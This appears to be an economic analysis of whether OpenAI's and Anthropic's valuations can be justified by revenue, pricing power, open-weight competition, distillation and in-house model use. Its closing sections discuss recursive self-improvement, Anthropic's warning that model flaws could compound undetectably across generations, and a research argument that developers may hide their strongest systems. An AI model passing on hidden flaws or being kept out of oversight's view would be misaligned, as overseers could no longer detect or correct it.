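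Older figures still circulate, but the total in Anthropic's November amendment replaces them. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion, citing a confidential draft. Anthropic's October filing gave no overall total, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Fried quotes an investor who reached $637 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reached roughly $800 billion.

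Subtracting the $895.4 billion from Anthropic's value would count it twice, because the cash margin already allows for these future costs. On the harsher path, Anthropic would spend about $2 trillion in year ten alone, so it would have to order far more computing than it has so far. Mowshowitz also expects it to need more computing.

The commitments become dangerous if revenue stalls. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would cost about $45 billion a year, more than half of the October run rate, before staff and other expenses. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. Its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, lets either side cancel with 90 days' notice. But Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft either could not be canceled or had to be paid even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity.

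### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI has published much less, so the best evidence about its plans is a private presentation that the Financial Times described in September 2026. OpenAI projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, about twice the roughly $178 billion that Peterson's main path for the company reaches in year five. It also projected a total cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, whereas Peterson's path has a small cash surplus over the first five years.

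Peterson tested the effect by replacing his first five years of cash with the reported deficit. The revenue OpenAI needs in year ten rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion, or from $347 billion to $443 billion on the easier assumptions. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow from $350 billion in 2030 by roughly 36% a year to reach $1.63 trillion, but only by about 5% a year to reach $443 billion.

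In the easier case, the hard part is reaching $350 billion in revenue. OpenAI's run rate was almost $50 billion in September 2026, so it would have to rise about sevenfold in around four years. The company was also seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, counting the new money, the revenue Peterson's calculation requires rises to $593 billion in the easier case and $2.25 trillion in the harder one.

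### Compare the requirement with world spending on AI

Peterson imagines that in 2036 the world's final customers spend $2 trillion, $5 trillion or $10 trillion a year on AI software and services, including work that AI completes for them. He then works out how much of this spending OpenAI and Anthropic would have to collect to reach the required revenue. The last two rows of the table repeat the comparison for Anthropic alone at its first-day price.

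| Companies and assumptions | Revenue needed | Share of $2 trillion | Share of $5 trillion | Share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, 15% and 25% | $2.79 trillion | 140% | 56% | 28% |
| Both, 10% and 40% | $0.73 trillion | 37% | 15% | 7% |
| Anthropic alone, 15% and 25% | $2.69 trillion | 134% | 54% | 27% |
| Anthropic alone, 10% and 40% | $0.71 trillion | 35% | 14% | 7% |

A share above 100% means the companies could not earn enough even if they received every dollar customers spent. Either the price is too high or at least one assumption is wrong. The market could be larger, the margin higher or the required return lower, or the companies could earn money outside this market, for instance from advertising.

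A share below 100% is possible in principle but may still be unrealistic. Peterson splits it into the fraction of customers' spending that reaches any model developer and the fraction of that money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If half of all spending reaches developers and these two companies get 70% of it, their combined share is 35%. In a $5 trillion market they would collect $1.75 trillion, more than twice what the easier case requires but about $1 trillion less than the harsher one requires.

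None of the three market sizes is a forecast. The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend about $1.04 trillion on AI software and services in 2026, though its categories differ from Peterson's and its total may include some sales between businesses twice. Spending would have to grow by about 17% a year to reach $5 trillion in 2036, and by about 25% a year to reach $10 trillion.

At its first-day price, Anthropic alone would need almost as much of the market as both companies together needed at their spring prices. An analyst who checks each company separately can easily miss how much they need combined. Two plans that each need half of a $5 trillion market may look achievable on their own, yet together they would leave nothing for Google or anyone else.

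### Errors in reading the accounts

In September 2026, OpenAI indicated that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. The following month it told investors that the figure was $20 billion lower, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Mills (2026), citing sources, reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher number had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the difference did not reflect lost business.

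A developer can count sales made through a partner gross (in full) or net (after the partner's cut). Its cash is the same either way, but its valuation is a lower multiple of gross revenue. At $852 billion, OpenAI was worth 12 times its gross revenue and 17 times its net revenue.

In a reverse valuation, the choice matters more for the margin than for the starting revenue. Suppose OpenAI kept $15 billion in cash a year. That would be 30% of $50 billion in revenue but only 21% of $70 billion. Applying the 30% margin to $70 billion would give $21 billion, overstating the company's cash by $6 billion.

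Using one company's ratio to convert another's revenue is also unreliable. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue still comes through cloud marketplaces. If the marketplaces' fees are the same share of those sales as in 2025, subtracting them would lower Anthropic's October run rate from $81 billion to about $75 billion, a much smaller correction than OpenAI's.

Losses can mislead even more. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $10 note can be exchanged for one share and the share rises to $30, the company records a $20 loss because it now owes the lender something worth more, but no cash leaves the company. Most of the third quarter's net loss of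 $23.3 billion came from the same kind of charge.

Other shareholders bear a cost, since the lenders end up owning part of the company. But a fully diluted share count should already include the lenders' shares, so an analyst who also deducted the accounting loss would count that cost twice.

Depending on the measure, Anthropic's margin for the same six months could be almost anything:

| Measure | Amount | Share of revenue |
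|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion | −495% |
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion | −4% |
| Adjusted operating profit, without share-based pay and donated shares or other non-cash gifts | $1.6 billion | 10% |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion | 24% |

The last figure isn't comparable to the 25% cash margin that Peterson assumes for a mature developer, although the two look very close. Peterson's margin subtracts spending on buildings and equipment, whereas cash from operations does not. Anthropic is developing its own infrastructure, so the difference could become large.

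### Whether access sales could be enough

Subscriptions could supply only a small part of the revenue. Peterson imagines OpenAI with 200 million consumer subscriptions, four times the number it reported in February 2026, and 100 million business seats, about 11 times as many as it had then. Together they would bring in $52.8 billion a year. Metered use would have to supply the other $295 billion on the easier assumptions, or $1.27 trillion on the harsher ones. To earn all the revenue required under the harsher assumptions from $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would need 5.5 billion subscribers, about two thirds of everyone alive.

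The case for access sales therefore depends on companies using far more AI, and there is good evidence that they can. Among firms that already had ChatGPT's enterprise plan in June 2025, the amount of text the models produced roughly quadrupled by March 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were paying it about nine times as much, according to Rijo. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that this came to less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. These companies could spend ten times as much and it would still be less than 1% of their expenses.

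More computing capacity would raise revenue if developers are turning customers away. Peterson multiplied the data centre capacity OpenAI plans to have by the end of 2028 by its 2025 revenue per unit of capacity, and got about $100 billion a year. Self-improving AI could also widen the market and cut the cost of serving it, though customers would still have to pay more than that cost.

But revenue from existing customers grew ninefold from a small base, and it can't keep growing that fast for long. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and many customers pay by use without committing to stay for several years. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those months, about $2 billion, came from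 customers who were breaking its rules, and it could lose this money by enforcing them.

Selling access could plausibly justify the spring valuations for investors who accept a 10% return and believe in a 40% margin. Investors who want a 15% return and expect a 25% margin would need the two companies to take more than half of a $5 trillion market, unless the companies also earned a very large income from other sources. Both companies' revenue is currently ahead of the required path, so we would learn little from further growth figures. The most useful number to ask a developer for is the cash it keeps after training its next model and paying for its data centres.

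## Estimate how much of the value the developer keeps

A developer can earn the revenue its valuation requires only if customers pay it enough of what AI is worth to them. Value capture is the share of a technology's economic benefit that its developer receives as income. This share can be tiny even when the technology is worth trillions, because customers keep much of the benefit when developers compete, and suppliers charge for what they provide.

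### Why inventors usually keep so little

In the best-known estimate, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus calculated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit their innovations brought to society. He studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When an innovation cuts costs, prices fall too, but by less than costs if the innovator keeps some of the saving. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity growth with profits above the normal return on investment.

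Nordhaus put the innovator's initial share of the saving at about 7%, and judged that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up. Suppose an innovation saves the economy $1 billion every year. The innovator would get $70 million in the first year, $56 million in the second and about $9 million in the tenth. At a discount rate of 10%, that adds up to 2.3% of the total benefit.

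This estimate is an average for a whole economy, so it doesn't forecast what any one company will keep. It depends heavily on the assumed speed of copying, and the period it covers ended before smartphones and most of today's large internet companies. It also measures only extra profit, while revenue must cover costs and a normal return as well, so it doesn't imply that a developer's revenue would be 2% of the benefit.

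The 2.2% estimate is still a useful check on a valuation. In the harsher case for Anthropic's first-day price, the company produces $671 billion of cash in year ten. If that were 2.2% of the benefit from its AI, the benefit would be about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. The comparison is rough because part of the cash would be a normal return, but investors who pay that price must expect Anthropic to keep far more than the average innovator does.

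Economist David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains that if rivals can easily copy an invention, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to earn money from it. One of his cases is the British company EMI, which developed the CT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, servicing and support, which established medical equipment companies were better placed to provide. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

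Peterson applies this reasoning to AI, suggesting that a drug company with factories or a sales network could earn more from a discovery than the developer whose model helped find it. Developers have complementary assets of their own, such as OpenAI's billion weekly users. These assets matter more as models become easier to copy.

In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs consider an extreme case in which intelligence becomes so abundant that its competitive price approaches zero. Firms could then have many valuable ideas but struggle to profit from them, and any profit might go to the owners of whatever remained scarce. They present this as a possibility to study. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out.

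### How a saving of $100 is divided

Suppose a model does a job that saves a customer $100, and the developer spends $10 on computing to run it. The two sides have $90 to divide. (These figures are invented.)

If nobody else can do the job, the developer can charge just under $100 and keep almost all of the $90. If a second developer has an identical model, each can undercut the other until the price reaches $10, and the customer gets the $90 instead.

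Close rivals are rarely identical. Suppose the second model makes a few more mistakes and saves the customer only $92. Its developer can't charge less than $10 without losing money, so it can offer the customer a gain of at most $82. The first developer can match that offer by charging $18 and keep $8.

Now suppose the only alternative is a free open-weight model that is six months behind. It saves the customer $70, and a hosting company charges $4 to run it, which leaves the customer $66 better off. The developer can charge up to $34 and keep $24.

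| The customer's best alternative | Highest price | Customer keeps | Computing | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $10 | $90 |
| An identical rival | $10 | $90 | $10 | $0 |
| A close rival that saves $92 | $18 | $82 | $10 | $8 |
| A free model six months behind, which saves $70 | $34 | $66 | $10 | $24 |
| A free model three months behind, which saves $85 | $19 | $81 | $10 | $9 |

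Halving the free model's lag cuts the developer's profit by more than half, because the free model is also cheaper to run. A developer facing both a close rival and a free model has to match whichever offers the customer more. With the rival that saves $92, the developer can't charge more than $18, however far behind the free model is.

The $24 also lasts only six months, because by then the free model does the same job equally well for $4, which is less than the developer's own computing costs. The developer then needs a new model that can do harder jobs, and the profit on the old one has to help pay for it.

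### How rivals and open-weight models affect prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms can buy access to hundreds of models. The cheapest model that could match GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what GPT-4-level models had cost two years earlier. At a given level of measured ability, open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

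Most closed models, though, kept their launch price until they were retired, and their successors usually launched at a similar price. The average price customers paid also stayed fairly steady during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Despite the 90% discount, open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter that December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may have missed real differences in quality, or that buyers worried about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

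Much of that reluctance disappeared in 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 78% of tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier. But closed models received nearly three quarters of the spending, so a token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much on average as one from an open-weight model. The pattern was similar on the cloud platform Vercel, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*).

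The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November, but developers did not necessarily cut their prices by that much. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to open-weight models and 33% to caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed. Caching also saves the developer computing, so it can lower the price without lowering the profit.

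OpenRouter's customers also differ from the wider market. Many are young software companies that can change models easily, while a bank with a yearly contract might take much longer to switch. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of all paid use of language models.

By late 2026, open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In the example above, the difference between those lags is worth about $15 per job to the developer, so an analyst should measure the lag on the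 work that customers pay for.

OpenAI's results on Vercel show that one month's prices can mislead. Vercel (2026) reports that between May and June 2026, OpenAI's share of tokens fell from 12.5% to 10.3% while its share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. This means its price per token rose by about 50% relative to the market. In July its tokens nearly doubled but, as noted earlier, their value at list prices rose by only about 15%, so the value per token fell by roughly 40%.

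Vercel explains the June figures by saying that customers sent OpenAI less work, but of a more expensive kind. A shift back towards cheap work could explain the July figures equally well, even if OpenAI changed no prices. An analyst with only the June figures might therefore have thought that OpenAI's pricing power was growing quickly, and one with only the July figures that it was collapsing.

Anthropic's position has been steadier. It took more than 60% of spending on Vercel in every month measured up to July, and in the latest month it processed only about 30% of tokens. Vercel also found that Anthropic's premium over other developers had widened. Customers use its models especially for coding and other work in which mistakes are expensive, so saving a few cents per task is unattractive if the cheaper model is more likely to break something.

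### How readily customers switch

Customers change models quickly but seem less willing to change developers. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. On Vercel, 81% of tokens in July 2026 went to models that were not available there six months earlier.

Often, however, the customer moves to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of the leading OpenAI and Google models hardly changed. The study compared usage before and after the release without a control group, so other events could have affected the result. But MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that Fradkin also found that new models seldom draw their users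 from rival developers.

Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms that used Microsoft's Azure cloud. More than half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their use to a single model. These firms were probably testing alternatives rather than dividing their work among suppliers. A firm that has tested a rival's model can threaten to switch when negotiating a discount, even if its usage never changes.

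This loyalty has limits. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, so a developer that falls behind can lose its position within months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models has shrunk and that developers increasingly have to compete on cost and reliability. In the $100 example, a smaller gap would raise the rival's saving from $92 towards $100 and push the first developer's $8 towards zero.

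### What suppliers take

Most of the $10 of computing in the example goes to cloud companies and chip makers. If many developers need scarce chips, a supplier can raise its price until it takes most of what the developer would have kept. A developer that can charge $34 for a job would still do it if computing cost $33. Anthropic faced a mild case of this when it rented computing at short notice in the third quarter.

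Developers also pay for distribution. Cloud marketplaces kept about 16% of what they sold for Anthropic in 2025. If the developer in the example sold its $34 job through such a marketplace, it would pay about $5.50 and keep $18.50 instead of $24. A cloud company can therefore earn twice from the same sale, once for the computing and once for finding the customer. If it owns shares in the developer, it also has a claim on the remaining profit.

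Fees vary with bargaining power. OpenRouter charges customers 5.5% when they buy credit, far less than Anthropic paid the cloud marketplaces. This may be because OpenRouter mostly supplies a connection, while the marketplaces also give access to large companies' existing budgets and contracts. OpenAI must share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total. Once it reaches that total, it will keep more of each sale without having gained any power over its customers, so an analyst who projects OpenAI's margin should model the end of these payments separately.

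### What customers gain as tasks get cheaper

Even a developer that keeps its customers may earn less from each job. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A cut of that size would lower the price of the $34 job to $20.40. If computing costs fell by the same percentage, the developer's percentage margin would stay the same, but its profit per job would fall from $24 to $14.40, so it would need 67% more jobs to earn the same profit.

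Until the autumn of 2026, customers responded to lower prices by buying much more. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between January and November, even though the average price fell sharply. The response then weakened. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use grew by 39% over the four weeks to mid-November while spending stayed flat.

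Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. The figure for OpenRouter fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. These figures come from comparing prices with use, so they include growth that would have happened without the price cuts. The true effect of price cuts was probably smaller, and by the fourth quarter they may have been reducing the total that customers spent, which would be worrying for developers.

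Large customers have also become more careful. According to data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August (Fortune, 2026). These customers supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. The most capable models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. Ramp's chief economist took this as a sign that customers were starting to treat tokens as a commodity. One month is a short period, and August is a holiday month for many firms, but a continued fall among these customers would matter more than the loss of thousands of small ones.

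### How a developer could keep much more

The main argument for a larger share is that the fixed cost of training favours developers with many customers. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion on a model that costs $10 per job to run. One sells a billion jobs, so training adds $5 to the cost of each. The other sells 250 million, so training adds $20. At a price of $16, the larger developer makes $1 per job and the smaller one loses $14. The smaller developer may have to leave the market, and the larger one can then raise its price.

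The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2025) study how such economies of scale, and the economies of scope that arise when one model can serve many products, could concentrate the AI market in a few companies. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) cites their work as one reason to take monopoly seriously. There is some evidence of concentration. The number of companies offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number offering open-weight models rose to 75. Four American developers took 95% of spending on Vercel in June 2026.

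Open-weight models weaken the argument, because a company that hosts one doesn't have to pay for its training. The number of hosting companies on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. Open-weight models also received 14% of estimated spending on Vercel in August, which suggests that the four large developers had lost share since June. But somebody must still pay to train open-weight models. If their developers ran out of money or stopped releasing them, developers of closed models could charge more.

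A developer might also make an early lead permanent. It could use its profits to buy more computing power and train better models, or have its models do the research needed to build their successors. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled this kind of compounding first-mover lead, which it calls "decisive economic advantage".

The argument depends on whether the leader improves faster than its rivals. Suppose two developers start with equally good models, and one improves its models by 10% a month while the other improves its models by 8%. After two years the first is 55% ahead. If both improve at 10%, a developer that starts six months ahead stays six months ahead, so it earns a steady profit from its lead but continues to face competition.

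A growing lead would be very profitable. If the free model in the example fell 12 months behind and saved the customer only $40, the developer could charge $64 and keep $54, more than twice what it kept with a six-month lead. (At that point it might prefer to keep its best model in-house.)

So far, leads have become shorter. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top benchmark score for roughly a year, while from April 2024 the lead changed hands much more often. Rivals can copy published methods, hire away staff, or train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). This record doesn't rule out a compounding lead in future, since AI was doing much less of the research in those years, but anyone whose plan relies on one should explain why copying would become harder.

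### What a single seller would do to adoption

A single seller would keep a larger share of the value AI creates, but the total value would be smaller. Suppose ten customers would each save $100 with AI and ten others would each save $40, and computing still costs $10 per customer. At a price of $100, only the first group buys, and the seller makes a $900 profit. At $40, both groups buy, but the profit is only $600. The seller therefore charges $100, and the economy loses the $300 that the second group's use of AI would have been worth after computing costs.

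The seller could recover that $300 by charging each group a different price. Sellers already do this to some extent by offering business plans with different features and giving discounts to large buyers, and charging for completed results could do it more precisely. Everyone would then use AI, but the seller would keep the whole $1,200. Customers may therefore not be getting most of the benefit even when adoption is wide.

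Jackson and Kanik study the same problem in a model of a whole economy, in which people build AI and AI replaces some workers. A monopolist charges more for AI than competing sellers would, which slows adoption and lowers total output. Fewer workers lose their tasks to AI, so workers' wages fall by less. The model compares perfect competition with a single seller, while the actual market is somewhere in between.

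According to Jackson and Kanik, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton (2025) show how a powerful seller's prices affect adoption, the wages of displaced workers and national welfare in a country that imports its AI. A high fee could do harm even when firms adopt the technology. If a firm pays a foreign developer $99 for AI that replaces $100 of labour, the firm gains only $1. The worker has to find another job, perhaps for less pay, and the $99 leaves the country. A regulator there would have good reason to care about the developer's share even if AI raised productivity.

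### Signs that pricing power is rising or falling

Pricing power is a developer's ability to charge more than its costs without losing customers to an alternative. Several observations taken over at least two or three quarters can show whether it is rising or falling, though no single number measures it.

| What to observe | Power is probably rising if | Power is probably falling if |
|---|---|---|
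| Price of a new top model compared with its predecessor | It is higher and customers still upgrade | The developer has to match rivals' cuts |
| Gross margin after a price change | It holds steady or rises | It falls |
| Share of spending compared with share of tokens | The gap widens for the same kind of work | The gap narrows for the same kind of work |
| Existing customers' total spending after a price cut | It grows | It stays flat or falls |
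| Lag of open-weight models on customers' own tasks | It gets longer | It gets shorter |
| Fees paid to marketplaces and partners | They fall when contracts are renewed | They rise when contracts are renewed |

In late 2026 these signs conflicted. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found that list prices for the top models had started rising again after falling, which is hard to explain if those models are becoming a commodity. Anthropic's premium on Vercel had also been widening. But Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price of a token on Vercel fell by 23.2% in August. Spending on OpenRouter had also stopped growing by November.

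The two sets of facts are compatible if the market is splitting. Developers may be able to charge high prices for the hardest work while earning almost nothing on routine work, which customers give to cheap models. Demirer and colleagues saw an early version of this, with customers paying an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation but $0.17 for translation. If this is right, a developer's income depends on how much hard work there is and how soon cheaper models can do it.

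List prices and token prices are public, but an analyst with access to the company should ask for gross margins by model and by type of customer. If prices fall by 40% and the margin stays the same, the developer has passed on a saving in its costs. If the margin falls from 60% to 30%, customers or suppliers are taking a larger share of the value. A developer can hide a falling margin for a while by selling more, because its revenue may keep growing even as it loses pricing power.

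## Decide whether to sell the strongest model or keep it in-house

A developer that has just trained the world's best model can sell access to it immediately or use it only inside the company (internal deployment). The weaker the developer's pricing power, the less profit it gives up by not selling, because competition would keep prices low and leave most of the benefit to customers.

A developer might also do both, by using a model in-house for a few months before selling it, or by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one. An analyst should therefore ask how long the developer plans to wait, what it will do with the model in the meantime, and what the wait will cost.

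### What selling brings in and gives away

Selling the strongest model brings in cash immediately, and customers show the developer where the model fails. One sale can also lead to others. Hobart points out in *Understanding Anthropic* (2026) that customers who write software with Claude often build products that call an AI model themselves, so Anthropic keeps earning after the programming is done.

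Selling access also exposes the model to distillation, in which a rival sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival doesn't need the original parameters and pays only the normal price of access. At $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $100,000, whereas OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5. The rival needs a decent model to start from, and the copy will usually be worse than the original. But even a partial copy shortens the developer's lead, and the price it can charge depends on that lead.

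A developer could keep its strongest model in-house and sell only a model distilled from it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to do this with their largest models, which are expensive to run. Customers would get a cheaper model, and rivals could learn only from that model.

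### The cost of a three-month wait

In an earlier example, a developer charged $34 for a job, spent $10 on computing and kept $24, until a free model caught up six months later. If customers buy 100 million of these jobs a month, the developer earns $14.4 billion after computing costs in those six months. Suppose the developer instead keeps the model in-house for the first three months.

The cost of waiting three months to sell the model depends on how rivals catch up. If they can do so only by distilling the model, they can't start until it goes on sale. The developer still gets six months of sales before they match it, and at a discount rate of 10%, starting three months late costs it about $0.3 billion. If rivals catch up through their own research, they keep working during the wait, so the developer has only three months left to sell before they match it and loses $7.2 billion.

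While the developer waits to sell the model, it can use $3 billion of computing that would otherwise have served customers. The wait is justified only if the in-house work is worth at least about $1.10 per dollar of computing if rivals depend on distillation, or $3.40 if they don't.

The $3.40 is what customers would have paid per dollar of computing. OpenAI earned only about $1.50 for each dollar it spent running its models in late 2025, so at its margins in-house work would need to return only about $1.50 per dollar of computing to match selling access. Falling prices therefore make in-house use more attractive even if the work becomes no more productive.

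The example leaves out two effects. Customers would keep buying the developer's previous model during the wait, which reduces the loss, but some would switch to a rival and stay there, which increases it.

### Why trading can't supply the required revenue

Financial trading is the obvious business for a developer that wants to profit from its model directly. A trader who predicts prices better than everyone else can make money without customers, and the advantage is worth less once others have it.

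Suppose a model's forecasts would earn $100 million a year for the only firm that had them. If a second firm gets the same forecasts, both try to buy the same underpriced shares, so the price rises sooner and their combined profit falls. If combined profit is inversely proportional to the number of firms, ten firms would make $10 million a year between them, and a developer that sold the forecasts to all ten could charge no more than that in total. The developer would earn much more by trading on the forecasts itself or by selling them exclusively to one firm. An exclusive sale would also spare it from risking its own capital.

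Most uses of AI don't work this way. If a model saves one hospital $10 million on paperwork, it can save nine other hospitals the same amount, and the developer gains by selling to all ten.

The size of the trading industry limits how much a developer could earn from trading. The world's trading firms earn very roughly $200 billion a year in net trading revenue, and the most successful firm earns perhaps $50 billion. Trading firms can have higher margins than a developer that sells access, so comparing cash is fairer than comparing revenue. The table assumes that a developer takes over the entire industry and keeps 60% of its revenue, or $120 billion a year, as cash. It uses the two companies' spring valuations and Anthropic's first-day price.

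| Companies and assumptions | Revenue needed in year ten | Multiple of all trading revenue | Cash needed in year ten | Share that all trading could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 15% discount rate and 25% margin | $2.79 trillion | 14 | $698 billion | 17% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 10% and 40% | $0.73 trillion | 3.7 | $293 billion | 41% |
| Anthropic alone, 15% and 25% | $2.69 trillion | 13 | $671 billion | 18% |
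| Anthropic alone, 10% and 40% | $0.71 trillion | 3.5 | $282 billion | 43% |

Even with a complete monopoly on trading, Anthropic would make less than half the cash it needs in the easier case. If it only matched the most successful trading firm, it would make about $30 billion in cash, or 11% of what it needs in the easier case and 4% in the harder one.

The industry will probably grow, but at 5% a year its revenue would reach only about $326 billion by year ten, less than half of the $733 billion that the two companies need in the easier case. The conclusion would hold even if the $200 billion figure were wrong by a factor of two.

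A developer that dominated trading would also find its profits harder to sustain. Trading profits come largely from other people's mistakes, and those people would trade less, or more carefully, if they kept losing to the same opponent. Trading could still be a very good side business. But a developer that relies on it to justify a valuation near a trillion dollars should explain which other in-house businesses will supply the rest of the profit, and when, since ventures such as drug discovery take many years to become profitable.

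### AI research as an in-house use

AI research is the in-house use with the largest claimed return. One former employee of a leading developer told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At OpenAI's late-2025 margins, the same computing would have brought in about $150,000 from customers. If the estimate were right for all of a developer's computing, the developer should stop selling and use all of it for research.

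The estimate can't be right for all of a developer's computing. Developers do the most useful research tasks first, so later ones are worth less. New ideas also need experiments, which use the same scarce computing. A developer should move computing from customers to research only until the next dollar of computing would earn the same from either use. Suppose the first $1 billion of computing spent on research returns $10 billion, the second $3 billion and the third $1.2 billion. If each $1 billion of computing could instead earn $1.5 billion by serving customers, the developer should use the first two billion for research and the third to sell access.

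Some evidence shows what developers gain by using their models for research. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. But writing code is only part of research. If coding took up half of a 100-hour project and became eight times faster, the project would still take about 56 hours, making research about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast.

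A much larger return would depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build more capable successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI has set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies benefit when investors believe these timelines, though they also know best how fast the work is going.

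Research earns nothing until the developer uses the result. A company that keeps a model in-house to build a better one must eventually sell the better one, or find a business of its own that is much larger than trading. The gain comes from a longer lead, which more than doubled the developer's profit per job in the $100 saving example. If an analyst has already forecast high sales of future models, adding a separate value for the in-house research that will produce them would count the same income twice.

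### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's plans

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a bet on recursive self-improvement. He summarises the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The phrase may not be the wording Anthropic gave investors, but the company does use it in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). That paper describes the stages of AI's role in Anthropic's work, from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that work for hours. "Closing the loop" is a future stage, with no date, in which agents could become capable of building and training models.

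In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that this method could let a flaw in today's models pass into later versions of Claude and compound in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). The company might also notice a sharp acceleration in its development only after it had happened.

These warnings concern revenue as well as safety. If a flaw passed through three generations of models before anyone found it, Anthropic might have to stop selling all three, and it earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

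Under the plan, Anthropic could still sell its best models while using each one to build the next, and the sales would help pay for computing. The two uses conflict only when computing is scarce or rivals can learn from the models Anthropic sells.

### Whether companies will keep their best models secret

In April 2025, before either company had disclosed much of this, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argued that companies would increasingly keep their strongest systems to themselves. The paper came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its argument starts from the cost of researchers, who are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers. The first company to automate their work improves its models faster, uses the better models to automate more of the work, and so keeps extending its lead, which the paper calls a "winner takes all"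 dynamic. That company has less reason to sell its best system and a good reason to hide how far ahead it is. Stix and colleagues expected that some systems might stay in-house for as long as they were in use.

This is an argument from incentives, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about what companies run internally. Sales since then don't show a retreat from the market. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from recently released models, which it probably wouldn't if it had begun to keep its best work to itself. It could still have a better model that it isn't selling.

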